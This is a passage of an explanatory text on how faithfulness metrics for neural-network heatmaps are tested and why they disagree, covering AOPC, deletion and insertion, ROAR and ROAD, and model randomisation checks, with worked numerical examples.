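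Other papers, such as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), report the area under the curve, where smaller is better. This measure and the AOPC rank heatmaps identically for a given network and image, because the AOPC is the starting score minus the average height of the curve (0.9 − 0.55 in the first row).

### The 2015 comparison

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with deconvolution and with gradient saliency, which they call sensitivity. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. CaffeNet classified the images from ILSVRC2012, a part of ImageNet that mostly shows objects. A network trained on MIT Places classified the images from SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes.

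Each region measured 9 × 9 pixels. They destroyed 100 regions per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the process 10 times to reduce the effect of chance. They filled the regions with uniform random noise because they wanted a region to count as highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. Others object that noise makes images unlike those the network was trained on. Every heatmap explained the class that the network predicted, so the test needed no labels. Running two configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

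LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and LRP-ε did slightly better than the αβ rule, although Samek and colleagues tuned neither. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random order. Sensitivity came last of the three methods. It did worse than the random order on SUN397 but better on MIT Places with the same network, at least for the first steps.

They attribute this difference to the training data. SUN397 images are unlike those the network was trained on, so the gradient there describes a part of the function that training didn't shape properly. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The sensitivity maps were also at a disadvantage because they have no sign. They don't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and destroying evidence against a class raises its score. That is true on every dataset, so it can't by itself explain why the maps did worse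 on SUN397.

All the methods differed less from removing regions in random order on the two scene datasets than they did on ILSVRC2012. Samek and colleagues suggest that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so the order of removal matters less.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from two convolutional networks and an early form of LRP that used one rule for every layer, before composites became common. The comparison also left out gradient × input, the method closest to LRP-ε when ε is small, and integrated gradients, which appeared only in 2017, the year the comparison came out in a journal.

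### Smaller files and better networks

Samek and colleagues also measured how complex the heatmaps were. They reasoned that a good map highlights only the relevant regions, so it should compress well. The table gives average file sizes in kilobytes, first as PNG and then as JPEG.

| Dataset | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 183 / 25 | 166 / 20 | 154 / 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | 177 / 22 | 164 / 18 | 154 / 13 |
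| MIT Places | 183 / 25 | 167 / 20 | 155 / 14 |

LRP's heatmaps had the smallest files on every dataset, and ranking the methods by the heatmaps' entropy, a measure of randomness, gave the same order. But file size is calculated from the heatmap alone, without using the network. A blank heatmap, or one with a single dot in a random place, would score better than all three methods. If a network really does use scattered parts of its input, a simple heatmap is less faithful than a scattered one. Samek and colleagues treat complexity only as an auxiliary criterion.

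In their last experiment, they tracked one network as it trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that AOPC rose along with the network's performance. They suggest that a well-trained network relies on meaningful structures while a poorly trained one relies on global image statistics, so AOPC might help judge a network without labelled test images. But they gave no correlation coefficient and left a proper investigation to future work.

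Later work gives a reason to doubt that reading. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that AOPC depends on the network as well as on the heatmap. They compare two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and the exact decomposition of each is known. Removing inputs in the order of that decomposition gives an average fall of 0.75 for f₁ and 0.90 for f₂ (excluding the zero for the intact input). The two heatmaps are equally good, but f₂ relies on fewer inputs, so its output falls sooner. The difference can be large in real networks. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest AOPC that any removal order could achieve was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another.

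A network at two stages of training is in effect two different models. AOPC could have risen on CIFAR-10 because the network came to rely on fewer regions or gave higher scores before any were removed, even if the heatmaps were no more faithful. The same caution applies to Samek and colleagues' remark that the ILSVRC2012 heatmaps were better than those for scenes, since a different network classified each dataset. Their comparison of LRP with rival methods is safer, because when Edin and colleagues rescaled AOPC to each model's possible range, the ranking of attribution methods within a model rarely changed, although the ranking of models often did.

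### Removing the least relevant regions, and adding regions back

Destroying the highest-ranked regions tests only the top of the ranking, so researchers also run the test with the least relevant regions first. With a good map, the score should then stay high for a long time, so a smaller AOPC is better. For maps with negative values, the regions at the bottom are the strongest evidence against the class, and removing them can raise the score above its starting value. Bach and colleagues' second condition instead started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, treat the two orders as competing measures, and both depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

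Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced a widely used pair of tests:

- *Deletion* removes pixels in order of relevance until nothing is left, and records the probability of the class. A small area under the curve is good.
- *Insertion* starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most relevant first. A large area under the curve is good.

Deletion sets pixels to a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often guess the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Insertion uses blur because pixels restored to a blank canvas form shapes with sharp edges. If the restored region is oval, the network may classify it as a balloon.

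Insertion produces the same images as removing the least relevant regions first, but in reverse order, as long as the filling is the same. For example, restoring only the ten most relevant regions gives the same image as removing everything except those ten. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) accordingly reports identical areas for removing and adding words with methods such as LRP, differing only in whether a high or low value is better. In Petsiuk and colleagues' version, deletion and insertion differ in both the order and the filling, so either difference could explain a disagreement between the two tests.

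Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to evaluate their own method, RISE, which applies thousands of random masks to an image and averages them, weighting each mask by the probability the network assigns to the class when that mask is applied. On ResNet50, RISE did better than the gradient-based method Grad-CAM on both tests, with a lower deletion score (0.108 versus 0.123) and a higher insertion score (0.727 versus 0.677). But the tests favor RISE, because it also builds its maps from the network's responses to partly hidden images.

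According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps score better on deletion, while spread-out maps score better on insertion because they restore more secondary information early. The paper prefers deletion because its first altered images stay close to the original. This reason is sensible, but deletion is also the test on which the paper's own method did best.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

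DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two similar measures for text. They start from a rationale r, the set of words that supposedly supports a prediction. If m(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the rationale and 0.85 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.6, the drop from 0.9 to 0.3, and higher is better because removing a good rationale should lower the probability. Sufficiency is 0.05, the drop from 0.9 to 0.85, and lower is better despite the name, because a good rationale alone should give almost the same probability as the full text. To score a heatmap, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens as the rationale in turn and average the results, an idea they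 credit to Samek and colleagues.

They applied both measures to a network that classified film reviews. They also scored how well each method's ranking agreed with the passages people had marked as evidence.

| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
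| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. It agreed with people only slightly more than random scores did, yet it scored best on both removal measures. The attention weights agreed with people most but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. This is consistent with plausibility and faithfulness being separate properties, although LIME, like RISE, learns from altered inputs and is then tested on altered inputs.

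### Do removal tests favour LRP?

All five researchers who ran the 2015 comparison had also worked on the paper that introduced LRP. They argue that region perturbation does not artificially favor their method, because the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by relevance, while LRP is defined by conservation. AOPC uses only a heatmap's ranking, so making the heatmap sum to the classifier's score can't directly improve its result. They even think the comparison slightly disadvantages LRP, because they designed it for classifiers where a score of zero means complete uncertainty. The networks in the comparison were trained only to give the correct class the highest score, so their point of greatest uncertainty was probably above zero.

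That answers the worry about conservation, but the test favours decomposition methods for another reason. In a linear model, setting input i to zero lowers the score by exactly wᵢxᵢ, so no order can achieve a higher AOPC than ranking the inputs by wᵢxᵢ. In the earlier example of the two investments, removing the larger contribution first gives an AOPC of about $73,000. The sensitivity ranking removes the other investment first and gets about $42,000, even though it correctly identifies the better place for the next dollar. Samek and colleagues concede that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem", so its low score is weak evidence that its maps were wrong about sensitivity. Deconvolution is a fairer comparison in this respect, since Zeiler and Fergus meant it to show which patterns in the image produced a response.

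In a deep network, one can search directly for the order of removal that makes the score fall fastest. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends using this search as an upper baseline and a random order as a lower one. It also notes that the order found by the search is a valid explanation, related to methods that hide parts of the input. A removal test therefore measures how close a heatmap comes to an explanation based on removal.

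Such an explanation also assigns relevance to inputs that carry no information of their own, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows for linear models. For example, in Haufe and colleagues' model x₁ + x₂, setting the noise-cancelling x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to −4, so a map that ranks x₂ first scores well on the test.

A fast fall in the score can also be misleading. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) repeated pixel flipping on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, replacing the removed pixels with content that blended into the surroundings. With integrated gradients, the score fell fastest at first and then levelled off. In a photograph of a Swiss mountain dog, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the score, although the dog looked almost intact. The review concludes that integrated gradients found the pixels to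 which the network was most sensitive without finding the whole pattern, and that LRP did not have this problem. But if the score did depend on those few pixels, a map that ranks them first is faithful about them. Marking it down because people can still recognize the dog reintroduces plausibility as a criterion.

Independent results don't show a general advantage for LRP. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) ran deletion and insertion on several methods, including these four:

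| Method | Deletion, CIFAR | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, CIFAR | Insertion, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 0.127 | 0.014 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.127 | 0.014 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.029 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| RISE | 0.124 | 0.044 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LRP-ε and DeepLIFT, which are nearly the same method, tied for the best deletion score on ImageNet. Both were far behind RISE on insertion with the same images.

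## Why do removal tests disagree with one another?

A removal test must replace the pixels it removes, for example with grey, noise or blur. The resulting image is unlike anything seen in training, so the network's score may fall because it lost evidence or only because the image is strange. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. Deletion, insertion and region perturbation each replace pixels differently, so the choice of replacement is an obvious possible cause when they disagree.

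Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-50, an image network that classifies 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the necessary information, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images. Any heatmap, even a random one, would have looked good at this level of removal.

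### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
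4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

ROAR trains a new network on images with pixels already greyed out, so a fall in its accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information it couldn't find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR for 18 methods on three sets of photographs and trained five networks for every setting. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level of removal. These three methods also did no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. Without retraining, they had seemed to work.

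SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. LRP was not among the 18 methods, and Hooker and colleagues warn against treating the three basic methods as representative of others.

The signs of the pixel values may explain part of the poor result. Squaring a basic map, without averaging anything, made it slightly better than random. Squaring keeps the positive values in the same order and only moves strongly negative ones up the ranking, so the original map must have ranked some informative pixels too low.

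### What a retrained network can tell us

Retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose a network recognises birds by their beaks, and the heatmap correctly marks the beak. ROAR removes the beak from every photograph and retrains the network, which learns to use the wings instead. Its accuracy stays high, so a correct heatmap gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that AOPC measures one particular network, while ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

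Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a map can score better on ROAR while containing less information about the model. Their example has only two inputs, the correct label and a coin toss. An informative map marks whichever input the model relies on. A map that always marks the label, whatever the model does, contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing the marked input always removes the label.

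Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks are not the network being explained, and that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy. They expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last redundant feature is removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that when integrated gradients or guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Either those maps are poor or the images are very redundant, and ROAR alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

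An artificial dataset from Hooker and colleagues makes the difference clearer, though not quite as they intended. All 16 inputs of each data point contain the same random noise at different strengths, and four of them also contain a weak signal about the class. When they removed the twelve uninformative inputs first, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they started removing the informative inputs. They conclude that the test without retraining gives a good score to a completely incorrect ranking.

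But the best linear model for this data gives weight to the twelve inputs because they help it estimate the disturbance and subtract it, as x₂ did in Haufe and colleagues' model. The twelve inputs carry no information about the class, so ROAR's result is correct for the data. The trained model still relied on them, and the test without retraining detected this. If faithfulness is about what a particular model computes, the simpler test gave the better answer here.

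### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels that don't depend on the network. One scatters the removed pixels at random, and the other covers a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs.

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
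|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better than the scattered holes as an explanation under ROAR, although neither mask contains any information about the network. This is probably because scattered holes leave enough neighbouring pixels to show what is missing.

This weakens the most striking result from Hooker and colleagues. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods and the random baseline removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Some of the large gap between the two groups of methods may come from the shape of the removed regions. A fairer baseline would use random masks that are as clumped as the masks under test.

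Song and colleagues also tested blurred heatmaps. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map (including uninformative baselines) and three levels of removal. As they point out, blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. But it can still make a ranking more accurate by averaging out noise, just as averaging several measurements does. The improvement after blurring is therefore weaker evidence of a bias than the result for the rectangles, which had no information to clean up.

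### When the holes give the answer away

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. An accurate heatmap marks the object, and ROAR covers it in grey. The retrained network can then use the position of the grey area to classify the image, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the accurate heatmap gets the worst possible score.

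Rong and colleagues analyse the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure I(C; x′ | M), the information in the remaining pixels. I(C; M) is the information in the mask's shape, and I(C; M | x′) is the information the mask adds when the filled image is already known.

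In the example, the answer (left or right) carries 1 bit of information, and the remaining pixels reveal nothing about it. The grey area makes the mask visible in the image, so knowing the mask adds nothing, and the left side of the equation is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling hid the mask perfectly, the last term would be 1 and the left side would be 0, as it should be.

Masks made from real heatmaps reveal a great deal about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images from the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

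Rong and colleagues' remedy is to fill in the removed pixels in a way that is hard to detect. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little random noise to prevent a network from recognising the averages. The test is called ROAD, for "remove and debias", and requires no retraining.

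One study ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the test and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | One fixed colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
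| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings. Filling them by interpolation made the rankings agree fairly well, and retraining then hardly changed them. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and more than an hour with ROAR.

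ROAD ranked the four versions of integrated gradients in roughly the opposite order from Hooker and colleagues. The version with ordinary SmoothGrad came first, followed by the plain version, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues used much larger photographs, though, so how removed pixels were filled in may not be the only reason for the difference.

Rankings can agree more closely and still be wrong. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) borrows two terms from psychological testing: a test is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. ROAD still favours blurry maps, since applying a Gaussian blur to the maps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons. Interpolation may add to this bias. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10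 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging neighbours can restore scattered removed pixels quite well, but not a solid block.

### Treating the filling as a separate choice

While ROAD replaces one filling with a better one, Blücher and colleagues compared 40 ways of removing pixels, from average colours to image-generating models that paint in plausible content. They scored each filling by how far it takes images outside what the network can handle reliably. Fillings with similar scores tended to produce similar rankings of attribution methods, so the choice of filling explained much of the apparent conflict between benchmarks. The filling also affected which removal order was more informative.

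Blücher and colleagues reduce the effect of the filling by subtracting the curve for "most relevant first" from the curve for "least relevant first". Achtibat and colleagues also score AttnLRP by the area between the two curves. Suppose the curves for a heatmap have average heights of 0.3 and 0.7, and a cruder filling lowers both by 0.2 because the images look stranger. The difference is still 0.4. A real filling won't lower both curves by exactly the same amount, so the subtraction can't remove the whole effect, but Blücher and colleagues found that it made the rankings consistent across the fillings they tested.

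However, subtraction hides when a method is good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at finding the most relevant ones. Rong and colleagues make the related point that perfect agreement between the two orders might not be desirable.

### Testing the tests

People need these metrics because attribution methods disagree. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5 in a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The survey also reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

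Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether the metrics rank attribution methods consistently from one image to the next. They used each metric to rank the methods on each image, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value they found for any version of a metric was 0.48, for AOPC with average-colour filling. They conclude that the metrics won't rank methods consistently on new images.

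This is a good reason not to choose a method after testing it on a few images. It's less clear that it counts against averages over thousands of images, which can be stable even if single images vary a lot. The variation may also reflect real differences in faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect a method to be more faithful on some inputs than on others, and α counts any such difference as disagreement between judges.

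MetaQuantus, which Hedström, Bommer and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests a metric by disturbing its inputs. A minor disturbance should leave the scores and the ranking of methods nearly unchanged, and a severe one should change them clearly. The test doesn't need a correct heatmap for comparison, and it can detect a metric that is erratic or hardly responds to anything. However, a metric that consistently scores blurry maps higher could still pass.

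Newer studies haven't settled on a standard. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) still fills removed areas with grey in its deletion and insertion tests. It compares its own method with nine others on an image transformer, including two versions of LRP, and reports that its deletion results differ significantly from those of all nine, with every p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. These p-values rule out chance, but not the possibility that grey filling suits one kind of map better than another. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, suggests that no single metric is enough for every task.

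### Three metrics and three answers

The metrics would sometimes disagree even if nobody had to fill in any pixels. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Infidelity uses the heatmap to predict how much each change to the input will lower the score, then averages the squared differences between the predicted and actual falls.

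A made-up text classifier shows the conflict. It scores how negative a review is by adding 4 if the review contains "dull" and 6 if it contains both "not" and "good". The review "dull, not good" scores 10. Removing either "not" or "good" lowers the score by 6, and removing "dull" lowers it by 4. On its own, "dull" scores 4, while "not" and "good" each score 0.

The table compares three maps for this review. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each map's top word as the rationale, and infidelity removes one word at a time.

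| Map | not, dull, good | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, 5 | 0.33 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 3, 4, 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 10, 0, 0 | 22.67 | 10 | 6 |

Map A scores better than map B on infidelity and comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Map B scores better than map C on infidelity but worse on comprehensiveness. Any two of the three metrics therefore rank at least one pair of maps in opposite orders. Map B is a serious candidate, since it gives the Shapley values and its values sum to the score.

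According to Shanklin and colleagues, a metric of this kind involves three choices:

- *Which comparisons to make.* Infidelity could remove all three words at once instead of one at a time. Map A would then predict a fall of 15 when the real fall is 10, while B and C would be exactly right.
- *What counts as agreement.* Comprehensiveness rewards a large fall in score, whereas sufficiency rewards a small one.
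- *How to combine the results.* Doubling every number in map A would make its infidelity much worse, but it wouldn't affect a metric that correlates relevance with the falls in score.

The paper rewrites eight existing metrics in these terms. AOPC and comprehensiveness, for example, differ only in the comparisons they make. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme, because it changes the model as well as the input.

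A heatmap can be interpreted to mean that the prediction depends on the marked words, that these words are enough to support it, or that each number predicts a change in the score. Standard metrics sometimes don't test one of these interpretations at all. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the largest weight in each explanation and checked whether the network's confidence moved in the direction that the weight's sign implied. Most of the nine methods they tested often got the direction wrong, and raw attention weights did worst. Four existing metrics, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness, failed to reveal the problem.

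### Poor measurements or different questions?

Some of the disagreement clearly comes from poor measurement. Rong and colleagues changed only the filling, and the correlation between the two removal orders rose from about 0 to about 0.6. If the two orders had simply tested different things, a better filling should not have raised the correlation so much. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the choice of replacement for a removed feature may be a matter of measurement in some settings and part of what is being tested in others.

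In the review example, there is no noise or strange image and every score is known exactly, yet the three metrics still disagree, so more accurate measurement can't resolve the disagreement. It seems sensible to deal with the filling first and then treat any remaining disagreement as a sign that the metrics may measure different things. For that remaining part, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use of an explanation has to justify the choice of metric.

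Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, which must include the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide up the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice is meant to show people where they fell short, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified. One of the official example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but the Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a more favourable profile.

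How to treat interactions between factors is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the interacting factors 2, so a notice that lists the two largest contributions names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

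Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it has the same weakness as leave-one-out scores. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit for it. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions, so their approach narrows the choice of metric but doesn't always determine it. A developer who has already seen the results could still pick the justification that suits them.

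## Does the heatmap change when the network changes?

Unlike removal tests, which alter the image, the model randomisation test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and checks whether the heatmap for the same image changes. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method gives it the same heatmap as the trained network, the heatmap can't be showing what the trained network learned. The test doesn't require choosing what to put in place of removed pixels, but it has other problems, which researchers have argued about since 2018.

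### Randomising from the output downwards

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the test. Its main version works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
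4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest trained. Their similarity measures included the structural similarity index (SSIM) and rank correlation. SSIM compares two images patch by patch, and is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They computed rank correlation both with and without the signs of the relevance values. The networks they tested included Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 blocks.

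| Method | What happened to the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed clearly |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Stayed the same |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Kept the object's outline, but the signs changed |

Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, which gives a coarse map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation, so it isn't surprising that both guided methods failed.

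In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one whose weights were all random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. A radiologist might find such a map convincing because it follows the bones.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned any real connection between images and labels. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still put positive relevance across most of a handwritten digit.

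The result for guided backpropagation was partly due to a programming error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomised. In the paper's own tests, randomising the last layer still didn't change the heatmap. The claim that guided backpropagation's heatmaps don't depend on any of the weights was therefore too strong, but they don't depend on the weights of the last layer, which determines the choice between classes.

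### Outlines that survive randomisation

Gradient × input keeps the outline because it multiplies the gradient by the image itself. Suppose five pixels have the values (0, 0, 5, 0, 3). With a trained network's gradient of (2, −1, 1, 4, −2), the map is (0, 0, 5, 0, −6). With a random gradient of (−1, 3, −2, 0.5, 1), it is (0, 0, −10, 0, 3). Both maps mark only the third and fifth pixels, so they look alike if the display omits the signs, even though both nonzero values have changed sign.

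Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in Inception v3. When they kept the signs of the heatmap values, the rank correlation between the original and new heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they dropped the signs, the bird in the photograph was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks. This is a good argument against judging heatmaps by eye, but a weaker one against the methods, because an input pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing to a weighted sum, whatever the weights are.

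LRP-0 shares this behaviour on ReLU networks, where it equals gradient × input. The 2018 paper tested LRP only in an appendix, using LRP-ε on handwritten digits. It barely covered the z+ rule, which has a more serious problem.

### Why the z+ rule gives different classes the same map

For a given image, passing relevance down through one layer with the z+ rule amounts to multiplying it by a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the share of upper unit j's relevance that goes to lower unit i. No share is negative, and each column sums to 1 because the rule conserves relevance. Explaining a different class changes the relevance that enters at the top, but not the matrices below.

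Take a network with two units per layer, and suppose every layer has the matrix [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]. Each upper unit then sends 60% of its relevance to one lower unit and 40% to the other. If the explanation of one class starts with all the relevance on the first unit and the explanation of the other class with all of it on the second, the two maps develop like this:

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Gap in each entry |
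|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.04 |
| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) | 0.00032 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of five with every layer, so after ten or eleven layers it would be about as small as the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. The product of a long sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same column c. The theorem applies when the sequence converges to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Multiplying a rank-1 matrix by any vector gives a multiple of c, so the starting vector can change the size or sign of the result but not its pattern. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which hides any change of size.

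The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives new columns that are non-negative combinations of the old ones, so they lie inside the cone. The cone narrows with each multiplication until it is practically a single direction.

The same argument explains the failure under randomisation. Randomising the upper layers changes the relevance that reaches the trained layers below. But the matrices of those lower layers stay the same, because the image passes through them as before. If their product is close to rank 1, the map hardly changes.

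### How close real networks come

The theorem concerns infinite products, so it doesn't establish how far the maps converge in a network with 16 or 50 layers. Convolutions also slow convergence, since relevance at one location can reach only nearby pixels. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured convergence on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs, and on a small six-layer network.

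They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards and measured the cosine similarity of the results. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Of the methods that modify the backward pass, all but LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, although the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. For the z+ rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

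They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. For the converging methods, the two maps had an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, they used the z+ rule on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and then "King Charles spaniel". The two maps looked the same, and after both were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reported size of their difference was 0.000371.

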